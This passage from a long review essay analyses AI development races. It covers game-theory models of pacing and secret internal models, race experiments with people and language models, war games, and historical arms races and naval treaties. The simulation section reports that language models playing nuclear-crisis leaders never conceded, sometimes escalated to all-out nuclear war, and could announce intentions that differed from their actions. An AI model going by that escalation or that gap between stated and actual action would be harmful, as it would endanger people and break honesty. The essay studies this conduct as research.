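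At a hazard between 0.05 and 0.10, the firms are thus in a stag hunt. For example, if both start at the safety level and the hazard is 0.075, pacing is worth 10 times current profit to each firm when both pace, and racing is worth 8 times when both race, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Above 0.10, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

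Faster safety work favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, one cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.02 and the other from 0.10 to 0.04. If the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the safety level, patience also favours pacing, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in a race. But in that version, a racing equilibrium can still exist even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can race.

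Firms that are level with each other will also not pause once they are too far above the safety level. At a hazard of 0.075, the formulas imply that the limit is about 1.0 above it, which the firms reach after racing for 2 units of time. Beyond that, both prefer to race because the wait for safety would be so long and the danger would continue throughout. At a hazard of 0.2, the limit is about 2.6.

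Firms can also support pacing with a threat that both will race forever if either departs from the agreed path. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat is credible, and it works under the same condition, that pacing is at least as good as racing. In some cases where r and the hazard are low enough (their sum must be less than α), the firms can do even better than pacing by taking turns at risky development.

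The model assumes that the firms agree on the safety level and how fast it moves. Two equally capable developers that disagree about the danger could both follow the strategy sincerely, with one pausing while the other races. The model also requires the discount rate to be higher than α − β, the rate at which joint progress raises profits, which is a demanding assumption for an industry that grows very fast. On the other hand, the model's firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society.

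### Hiding internal models

In the last part of the paper, a firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed period L before deploying it. The model becomes visible to the rival, and can earn profit or create danger, only once it is deployed. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race unseen for a period L and build a lead of (1 − g)L. If the rival then races at the same speed, the lead remains.

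The value of cheating therefore rises with L. In the running example with a hazard of 0.075, it is

13.3 − 5.3e^(−0.075L)

times current profit. This is 8 when there is no lag, well below the 10 from pacing, and reaches 10 when L is 6.3. Joint pacing is an equilibrium for shorter lags but not for longer ones. The table gives the corresponding limits for other hazards.

| Hazard above the safety level | Equilibrium strategies if capability is visible at once | Longest lag at which joint pacing is an equilibrium |
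|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Racing | None |
| 0.06 | Racing and pacing | 2.1 |
| 0.075 | Racing and pacing | 6.3 |
| 0.09 | Racing and pacing | 14.1 |
| 0.12 | Pacing | Any |

The limit is very sensitive to the hazard. A firm that thinks the hazard is 0.06 would cheat at a lag of 3, while one that thinks it is 0.075 would not. A limit of 6.3 looks generous if the time unit is a year, but if profits, hazards and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the limit would be about seven and a half months.

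With any lag in seeing rivals' progress, joint racing is also an equilibrium outcome, even at a hazard of 0.12. If two firms start level, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the other firm then determines how far the frontier has moved past the safety level.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an outside evaluator working within each company, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag before rivals see that progress. In their model, greater transparency lets a firm see sooner that its rival is advancing and respond. *Racing to Ruin* takes a less favourable view of transparency because its model is about learning sooner that a rival has stopped, which tempts a firm to wait for proof of that.

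The model leaves out the risk of a disaster from systems that a company uses only internally. This risk would make cheating less attractive, because a cheating firm would face it before earning anything from its new system. But the firm's rival would also face the risk before it could see that anything had changed.

### Copying a rival's last move

A simpler way to make restraint conditional is to be safe in the first round and then copy the rival's previous move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares this strategy with always being safe and always being unsafe. It simulates a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to imitate those that do well.

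A safe developer gives up some of its payoff in every round and advances at speed 1. An unsafe one advances faster, at speed s, but may suffer a personal setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In each round, unsafe work also has a chance of being discovered and earning nothing, which Han and colleagues call monitoring. This is a simple form of regulation, separate from how well rivals see each other. A conditional player always knows its rival's last move.

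In a short race for a large prize, copying a rival's behaviour makes no difference. A conditionally safe developer responds after one round, but by then its unsafe rival has a large enough lead to win the whole prize. Safe and conditionally safe developers therefore both prevail over unsafe ones only if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78 per cent at s = 1.5. The developers as a group would do better with safety once the risk is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 per cent. Between these two thresholds, they race unsafely to their own disadvantage.

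Copying matters more in a long race, where most earnings come from the rounds along the way. With s = 1.5 and no monitoring, Han and colleagues' formulas imply that always being safe is favoured over always being unsafe only if the risk of a setback is above 64 per cent. For conditional safety the threshold is 25 per cent, because a conditional player soon stops giving its unsafe rival a larger share of the market.

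The second figure is probably too optimistic, because the payoff formulas assign no risk of a setback to a conditional player that copies an unsafe rival for nearly the whole race. If that player ran the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Conditional safety would still do better than unconditional safety, but by a much smaller margin.

Strong monitoring reverses the order. If unsafe work is detected half of the time, always being safe has the advantage at any level of risk, while conditional safety needs a risk of about 17 per cent. This is because a developer that copies unsafe behaviour loses income when its own unsafe work is detected. Conditional safety is therefore mainly a substitute for a regulator, useful when nobody else punishes unsafe work and the race is long enough for a response to matter. In the short race, safety is harder to sustain with more developers,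 because a single unsafe one can take the prize.

### When the rival will deploy anyway

All these models let a developer influence what its rival does next. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the race is already under way and a player chooses only whether to deploy AGI first or let its rival do so.

Suppose deploying a system takes an investment of 1 and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If the system is safe, the first player to deploy gains V and the second gains nothing. If it causes a disaster, each player loses 20. Deploying first is better than coming second once V exceeds 1/0.8 = 1.25, but it has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (1 + 0.2 × 20)/0.8 = 6.25. Between these two values, a player deploys despite expecting a loss. At V = 3, for example, it expects −2.6 from going first and −4 from coming second. The paper calls this range the "suicide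 region". Doubling the harm from a disaster raises the upper end to 11.25 and does not change the lower end.

The preemption model's results differ from Fudenberg and Koh's because the models differ in what waiting can achieve. The preemption model includes safety research, which raises the chance of a safe system over time, but it compares only going first and coming second at a single moment. It leaves out the possibility that both players wait and deploy a safer system later. In effect, each player faces a rival that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh's firms behave much the same way when they have little trust in each other, but they stop when they expect a rival to notice and stop too.

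Different opinions about safety make the problem worse. If a player believes that its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 75 per cent, going first seems to prevent an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1. This equals the whole investment, so the player would deploy no matter how little the technology was worth. If two equally capable developers each thought they were the more careful one, both would reason this way, and a greater fear of disaster would make them hurry more.

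In the model, the remedy that bears most directly on rivalry is sharing the prize. In the example, if the second player received 44 per cent of V, neither would deploy until V reached 11.25, the point at which deployment benefits the two players taken together, but that is a very large share for a winner to give up. A penalty for deploying an unsafe system would also work, but it would have to be twice the harm that a disaster does to each player, which no company could pay after a global catastrophe. Smaller penalties would still delay deployment somewhat.

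According to the paper, verification would have opposite effects at different stages. Early on, a leader that can confirm its rival is far from being able to deploy has time for safety work. Near the end, a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. This part of the argument is informal and doesn't follow from the equations, but the laggard's behaviour matches the gamble that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe derive in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

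## Experiments with people, language models and war games

The models in the previous sections assume that players work out their best move. Real players may copy or misread each other, or carry on out of habit. Several researchers have watched people and language models compete in simplified AI races and crises. None tested a parity rule, but their games show how players treat a rival that is level with them, ahead or hard to judge.

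### A race between pairs of people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Domingos and Han paired people online and asked them to play two companies racing for technological supremacy. The game is a variant of the race that Han and colleagues modelled in 2019.

In each round, both players choose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move advances a player one step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. Each player earns 1 point if both play Safe and 2 if both play Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows when it will end. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they are level.

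Only a player that wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner that played Unsafe in six rounds out of nine has a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. The loser keeps its points from the rounds, however often it played Unsafe.

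The player with even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, so decisiveness is as high as it can be. Suppose both players would otherwise play Safe for nine rounds and earn 59 points each. If one plays Unsafe once, it finishes half a step ahead. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90 per cent, that player's risk is only 10 per cent, and its expected score is about 99 points.

Domingos and Han first find the equilibria of a restricted game in which a player must always play Safe or always play Unsafe. The table gives a player's expected points, where m is the maximum risk.

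| Player's strategy | Rival always plays Safe | Rival always plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − m) | 68 × (1 − m) |

Safe is a best reply to Safe when the maximum risk, m, is at least 1 − 59/121.6, or 0.515. Unsafe is a best reply to Unsafe as long as m is at most 1 − 5.4/68, or 0.921. Between these cut-offs the restricted game is a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which both players choose Safe and another in which both choose Unsafe. The groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent fall in that range, while in the 10 per cent group the only equilibrium is for both players to choose Unsafe.

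The cut-offs no longer hold once players can copy each other's last move, as the participants could. Always playing Safe is then not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can play Unsafe once, return to Safe and win by half a step. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the only equilibrium strategy is to start Safe and then copy the rival. This is partly because, in this game, a player who copies a rival that always plays Unsafe stays half a step behind, avoids any setback and earns 16.6 points on average. If it played Unsafe throughout, it would tie and expect only 6.8. A real AI developer in second place could not count on being safe, since a disaster might harm it whoever caused it.

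### What the participants did

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group. Given the spread of the data, the true difference could be as large as about six percentage points in either direction, and perhaps a little larger because partners influenced each other.

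Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group later, and its members played Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time, which is barely significantly more than in either of the other groups (p = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons). The groups also differed in composition, with South Africans making up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group, 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group. The differences in Unsafe play between the groups are no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, sex, age and risk preference.

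After these results, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. The coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which would raise a 50 per cent chance of an Unsafe move to 65 per cent. In the type of regression they had preregistered, however, the coefficient is 0.282 and not quite significant (p = 0.057).

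The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player was less likely to play Unsafe the further ahead it was. The coefficient is −0.296 per step of lead (p = 0.048), so one extra step would lower a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe to 43 per cent. If the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). In the regression that includes that choice, adding up the coefficients gives the association between a player's lead and playing Unsafe after each kind of round.

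| Previous round | Coefficient per step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.296 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.205 |

In the last two rows, players who were ahead were more likely to play Unsafe than players who were behind. But people who like Unsafe moves get ahead by making them, so a real tendency to take risks when behind may not show up in these figures. Domingos and Han warn that none of the coefficients shows cause and effect. An experiment that randomly gave some players a head start would test whether being ahead or behind itself changes how people play.

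### What the race cannot show about hidden capability

Participants raced under public information, meaning that after each round they could see their rival's last move, points, accumulated risk and progress. The two players had the same abilities and started level, so a gap between them could only come from their own choices.

More than half of all moves in the experiment were Unsafe, so visible and equal capability was not enough to produce restraint. Because capability was visible, the design cannot show how people behave when it is hidden. It also cannot show whether people would keep to a parity rule, because nobody could stand down. Even the Safe move carried a player forward, and a player who fell behind had no way to quit and save money.

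It is unclear which way secrecy would have changed this. If people do respond to their rival's last move, hiding the moves would stop an Unsafe move from provoking another, but it would also stop a Safe move from reassuring the rival. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy relies on that reassurance. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

A direct test would need three changes. The experimenter would assign players different speeds at random, show those speeds to some pairs but not others, and let players sit out a round without loss if their rival did the same. Comparing equally fast pairs across the two conditions would show whether knowing that a rival is equally fast makes people hold back or push harder.

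Older experiments on tournaments vary a player's position more directly. According to Domingos and Han's review, people often take greater risks when they have little chance of winning or when the winner takes most of the prize. This agrees with the laggard's gamble in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. They also find that the effect depends on details such as the contest's rules and whether a person has won or lost before. Few of these experiments involve a repeated race in which risky moves also bring faster progress. Domingos and Han point to one partial exception, a patent-race experiment that Zizzo published in 2002, which had several rounds and uncertain progress.

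Players' willingness to gamble when behind is evidence against the idea that superiority deters rivals, but only rivals who are already competing. A visible lead might still discourage someone from entering. The models of overconfidence suggest that hidden ability would weaken this discouragement when the prize is large. The AI race experiment could not test this because its participants had no hidden ability to be overconfident about.

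### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game in August 2026. Domingos and Han were on the team. In the main comparison, each of seven models played against copies of itself and received the same information about the race as the human participants.

The models' average behaviour varied widely. Pham and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict each player's choices from the state of the race, to see which conditions were associated with Unsafe moves. The table shows the share of Unsafe moves in the first five rounds and how much the statistical model relied on two of its five inputs.

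| Player | Unsafe moves | Weight of rival's last move | Weight of the gap in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | 7–34% | 13–27% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to people in how often it played Unsafe, but its rival's last move did little to predict the model's next move. Claude Sonnet 5 resembles people in how well the rival's last move predicted its next move, but not in how often it played Unsafe. The figure for this prediction is misleading for Claude Opus 5, which played Unsafe almost all the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. Because Opus 5 was playing a copy of itself, its rival's last move mainly reflected the risk level.

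People were also much harder to predict than most of the language models. For human players, the statistical model's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on Safe and Unsafe moves) was 54 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin. So the rival's last move was only a weak clue to what a person would do, even though it was the best one available.

The human players also differed more from each other. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns in how each player's first five rounds went. These covered 87 per cent of the players, and all eleven appeared among the people. GPT-5-nano's play fell into three of them 95 per cent of the time. Every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two, both beginning with Safe moves on each side. A simulated industry of copies of one model would therefore be far more uniform than a group of people, and probably more uniform than a group of companies.

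Neither people nor language models behaved as the theory predicts. Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population, predicts at its main settings that players will choose Unsafe 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 per cent. People chose it 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time. The evolutionary model fits their choices best when a strategy's earnings hardly affect whether it spreads, so the fit is weak evidence for the theory. Gemini 3 Flash did choose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, going from 100 to 72 to 54 per cent, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 per cent.

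Small changes to the instructions affected the models' play more than the rules of the game did. Pham and colleagues gave the models a one-sentence description of the company's executive, in six versions from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Replacing the most cautious version with the most risk-taking one raised the share of Unsafe moves by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks barely correlated with how they played (−0.015).

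The instructions also changed the apparent effect of being behind. In races with three to five players and no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. With a risk-taking executive, it played Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal, like the puzzling rows in the human data, arose because a player that often plays Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead.

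A more basic doubt is whether language models follow the game at all. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues questioned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, about the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but gave the right position after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the right expected payoff only 17 per cent. They did not run this test on the seven models in the table, some of which are much more capable. Still, a model may play Safe because of a mistake in arithmetic rather than out of caution.

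These simulations are a cheap way to test how much a result depends on wording, the number of players or the level of risk. They are poor evidence of how a company's leaders would respond to a parity rule. A researcher could get most of these models to play Safe by describing a cautious executive in the prompt, without changing any incentive.

### Secrecy and broken agreements in Intelligence Rising

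War games let players spy, lie, sign treaties and attack, which a two-button experiment doesn't allow. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about the path to radically transformative AI, which in the game means AGI or a comparably powerful set of AI services. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three main facilitators noticed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

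Players usually form four teams, which represent the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. On each turn, every team commits to up to two policy actions that it invents and divides its research effort among possible advances, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then judges the results, sometimes with dice. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll that reflects earlier safety work determines whether the system is safe.

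Of the studies in this section, this game comes closest to modelling private information about capability. In most games, teams behaved differently in secret than in public. A company might sign a treaty against advancing the frontier and then continue the research in secret. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and it often surprised its victims late in the game. A team could think it had a safe lead when its rival already had a copy of its best work.

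The few agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were fragile. The facilitator could ask each party privately whether it was complying, and usually at least one well-resourced team was not. Cheating was easier if the parties had put little effort into verification, but this was partly a rule of the game, so it is not a finding about treaties.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in games where all research was public, the companies almost always raced to advance as fast as they could. This fits the prediction that close rivals speed each other up when they can see each other's progress. But the researchers give no comparable figure for games with secret research, where racing may have been just as common and harder to notice.

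They also noticed that building up military forces could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. One explanation they offer is that rivals can see an army grow, whereas a team can build up cyber power in private. If that is right, visibility makes some kinds of build-up less destabilising even where it fails to prevent a race in research.

In quite a few games, the side in second place learned of the leader's project through public research or espionage and attacked to stop the leader from completing its system. The attackers tended to see a rival's success as a threat to their survival. The MAIM proposal relies on this response, but in the game the prospect of attack did not reliably make leaders hold back. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often required an agreement guaranteeing each state's autonomy, because the side that is behind then has less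 to fear from losing.

No team delayed the final deployment because of immediate safety concerns, even though facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players already knew and worried about the risks of AI. Some teams did agree to stop earlier, before anyone reached AGI, and those games often ended better. In these games, a threshold policy therefore had some chance of holding only if the threshold was set well before the final deployment.

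All of this comes from the recollections of facilitators who helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They had filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They describe how common secrecy was only in phrases such as "most games" and "quite a few", and they do not count how often a team misjudged a rival's progress. Most players came from Europe or the United States, so their portrayal of Chinese leaders is little evidence about China. The players also knew that the game would soon end, which gave them less reason to protect their reputation or wait for a safer system.

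A game like this can reveal possibilities that formal models leave out. The stolen lead is one, since most of the models assume that only research can change the capability gap. The game cannot show how likely such an event is.

### Misread rivals in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studies nuclear crises, where leaders must also judge what a rival will do next. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

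On every turn, both players simultaneously assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, with 0 for returning to the starting position, 175 for nuclear posturing and 450 or more for using nuclear weapons. The models were given only the descriptions, not the scores. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and told only the player whose action it had replaced.

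No model chose any of the eight concession options during the tournament. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Nuclear threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. Payne also found that conflict sped up when both sides had a reputation for doing what they said, although deterrence theorists usually treat credibility as a source of restraint.

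The models' forecasts were fairly good on average. In games without a deadline, Claude's were off by 85 points on Payne's scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The worst errors came in games with a deadline, and several concerned GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 seldom took extreme actions, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and the median of its most extreme action in each game rose from 175 to 900.

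In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude wrote that this suggested its opponent's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 had built a record of restraint over 18 turns, and Gemini forecast that it would launch a conventional attack on the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

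In both cases, the player that was ahead misjudged how far its rival would go, not how strong it was. Baliga and Sjöström's model of equally strong players centres on the same difficulty, which better measurement of capability would not remove. The cases also suggest that a player's past restraint is an unreliable guide to what it will do once it expects to lose for good. A developer that had followed a parity rule for years might still abandon it if it believed the race was in its final months.

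These results have several limitations. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the stakes in those scenarios, as well as the time limit, may have contributed to the change in GPT-5.2's play. The sample is small, with each model playing 12 games against the others. The models' written reasons make the errors easy to follow, but those reasons may not have caused the models' choices.

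The models' refusal to concede also doesn't show how governments would behave. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier for the models to learn than giving way, or that they may have treated every concession as ruinous to their reputation. He also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Human leaders who were losing might have chosen some of the eight options that Payne's models never used.

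## The record of states and industries

Governments have faced the same choices as the players in these games, but with real weapons and much more time to think. Political scientists disagree about whether states are more likely to fight when they are equally strong. Balance-of-power theorists think equality keeps the peace because neither side can expect to win. A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that war is most likely when a challenger catches up with the dominant state, a view known as power transition theory.

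### Equal power and war

Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, examines both theories with an ultimatum game. A challenger makes a single offer, and a defender either accepts it or fights. If the challenger knows the least that the defender would accept, it offers that and there is no fight. If it has to guess, it sometimes offers too little, and the defender fights. In both the model and a statistical analysis of states, Reed finds that uncertainty about what the defender would accept is greatest near parity, which makes armed conflict more likely there.

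A made-up example shows why parity might have this effect. Suppose the prize is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, and only the defender knows its chance of winning. The challenger thinks this chance could lie anywhere within w of its best guess. The challenger's most profitable offer then leads to war with probability 1 − 0.1/w if w is above 0.1, and never leads to war otherwise.

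An error of a given size in measuring strength matters far more between equals. If the challenger's estimate of the capability gap could be wrong by up to 0.85 in either direction, then on the curve from the worked example at the start, a defender that seems exactly equal could have anything from a 30 to a 70 per cent chance of winning. That makes w 0.2, and war follows half the time. If the defender seems to be ahead by 3, its chance is between 90 and 98 per cent, so w is only 0.04 and there is no war.

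If Reed is right, parity is dangerous mainly because equals can't judge each other's strength, and better measurement should reduce the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the opposite in a decisive race, where close rivals cut safety further once they knew they were equal. Both results can hold because Reed's states can divide the prize once they agree on who would win, while the racing states have no bargain available. Whether transparency would calm equally capable AI developers therefore depends partly on whether they have something to offer each other.

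The statistical evidence on parity is less settled than the theory. Large and powerful countries have more ability and more reason to fight, whoever their opponent is. Hegre's *Gravitating toward War: Preponderance May Pacify, but Power Kills* shows that most studies don't properly account for size, and that this affects the dispute over parity. The link between parity and armed disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappears in analyses that account for the conditions in which states first entered the international system. Yet among great powers already in a dispute, rough parity seems to have made war more likely between 1816 and 1989. That group is narrow, and the pattern can't show whether parity gets states into disputes.

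States may also create the uncertainty themselves. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* models two states that start with no secrets and choose how much to arm before they bargain. In a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain of its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. A developer under a parity rule could have a similar incentive, because a rival that knew its exact capability would know when the rule required the developer to stop competing.

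### Four misjudged rivals

In four well-known cases, a government acted on an estimate of a rival that turned out to be badly wrong.

| Case | Visible at the time | Belief | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain on German dreadnoughts, 1909 | Navy laws, shipyards, some early orders | 17 or more by spring 1912 | 9 |
| United States on a German atomic bomb, 1939–44 | German discovery of fission, strong physicists | Germany might be ahead | No large effort to build a bomb |
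| United States on a Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Very little | First test most likely in mid-1953 | First test in August 1949 |
| United States on Soviet long-range missiles, from 1958 | Sputnik and missile tests | Up to 500 by the early 1960s | 4 in 1961 |

When its rivalry with Germany began, Britain had an open policy of superiority at sea. The two-power standard of 1889 required it to have at least as many battleships as the next two naval powers combined. This didn't deter Germany from starting to build a large fleet under its navy laws of 1898 and 1900.

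Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the German programme, thought Germany could deter Britain with a weaker fleet, as long as Britain would lose too many ships defeating it. Suppose Britain had 60 battleships, and France and Russia had 40 between them. If Britain lost 25 ships beating Germany, its remaining 35 would be outnumbered by the other two navies, so Britain would prefer not to fight.

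The argument relied on France and Russia staying hostile to Britain, but Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and brought battleships home from distant stations. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, whose speed and uniform heavy guns made every older battleship obsolete. Britain led in the new type, but its many older ships now counted for less, so Germany had less ground to make up. An AI developer whose lead rests on one method could similarly lose that lead if a better method appears.

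The scare of 1909 began with reports that German yards were receiving orders and materials ahead of schedule. Some orders had in fact gone out early, but the Admiralty based its forecast of German shipbuilding on Germany's capacity. It wanted six new ships, and sceptical ministers offered four. After a public outcry, the government ordered eight.

In 1912, Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the British navy, suggested that Britain and Germany stop building warships for a year. If Germany dropped three ships, Britain would drop five. Germany declined. The pause would have left it the weaker power, a position it was building ships to escape. Verification was not the main obstacle, since each side could easily have checked that the other was complying.

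In the race to build an atomic bomb, the Americans were competing with a rival that had hardly started. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and physicists who had fled to the United States feared a German bomb. In 1942, however, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research, which continued on a small scale, mostly on reactors. American investigators became confident that the German effort was this small only after they captured papers in Strasbourg in November 1944.

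By then the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and it carried on. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left when he learned that Germany had no bomb. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, news that a rival has stopped can end the race. The news about Germany took more than two years to arrive, and in that time the project had acquired other purposes, including the war against Japan. Wartime secrecy was far stricter than anything at today's AI companies, which sell their products and hire each other's staff, so the delay is a poor guide to how long such news would take to reach them. AI projects seem more likely to resemble the Manhattan Project in continuing after their original reason is gone.

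From 1945, the United States had a clear lead as the only country with atomic bombs. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet one. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviets the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was largely a copy. The American success had also settled the greatest uncertainty, which was whether such a weapon would work.

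In patent-race theory, a follower quits because second place is worth nothing. But being the second country to build an atomic bomb was worth a great deal, since even a small arsenal could deter a larger one. Superiority in AI would be more likely to discourage rivals if it gave the first developer lasting dominance. If latecomers can still get most of the benefit, they are more likely to keep racing, as the Soviet Union did.

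American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test within days, although intelligence analysts had not expected a test for about four more years. The United States was much better at detecting its rival's progress than at forecasting it. A parity rule can rely on detection if developers can still stop once they learn that a rival has caught up, but a leader deciding whether it has time for extra safety work needs a forecast.

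In the case of the missile gap, which Emery-Xu and colleagues link to Soviet boasting, the United States instead overestimated its rival's missile force. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts who found no missile sites couldn't rule out sites elsewhere. Satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 the official estimate had dropped to between 10 and 25 launchers.

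The United States kept building long-range missiles after learning that it was ahead of the Soviet Union, and by 1967 it had 1,054. The Soviet Union kept building them too, and by the early 1970s it had more than the United States.

These cases are famous partly because the estimates were so wrong or the consequences so serious. A fairer sample would include rivalries that never turned into races. Around 1900, for example, Britain largely accepted American naval dominance in the western Atlantic. Hindsight also makes the forecasters look worse than they were. Some estimates described what a rival could do, and planners who prepare for the worst case usually overestimate the rival. The cases show that capable governments can misjudge a rival several times over, but not how often this happens.

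### Ratios for ships that could be counted

After the First World War, the naval powers restrained each other for more than a decade. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) at a ratio of 5 each for the United States and Britain, 3 for Japan and 1.75 each for France and Italy. Britain accepted parity with the United States, and Japan accepted a smaller capital fleet than either. The treaty also stopped most construction of new capital ships for ten years.

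American codebreakers helped settle Japan's tonnage limit. Japan had demanded 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but the codebreakers read the instructions to its delegates and learned that they would accept 60 per cent. In Reed's terms, the challenger (the United States) knew the minimum that the defender (Japan) would accept.

The treaty did not provide for inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it didn't need them, because capital ships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow their progress. American officials "regarded the capital ship as easy to count and difficult to hide". Espionage couldn't detect a small excess in tonnage, but the British Admiralty thought a small excess hardly mattered and was confident of spotting a large one.

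Limits on armies and air forces failed in the same period. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and conscription could turn civilians into soldiers. Reliable checks would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. Britain's stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspectors had exposed the shortage, France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack, might have concluded that the guarantee was worthless.

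Coe and Vaynman cite the Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War as evidence that inspectors could have verified limits on land and air forces. British and French officials believed the supervision worked, but they may have been too confident, because from the mid-1920s Germany secretly trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go.

The naval treaty restrained only what it covered, so spending on other weapons continued and the naval powers competed in building cruisers instead. Japan announced in 1934 that it would withdraw. The treaty's main lesson for AI is that rivals can keep to agreed levels of strength, including unequal ones, if they can count what determines that strength and have time to respond to cheating. Data centres, like capital ships, are large and hard to hide. But the chips inside them, like aircraft factories, can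 be put to different uses, either serving customers or training a new frontier model.

### When inspection reveals too much

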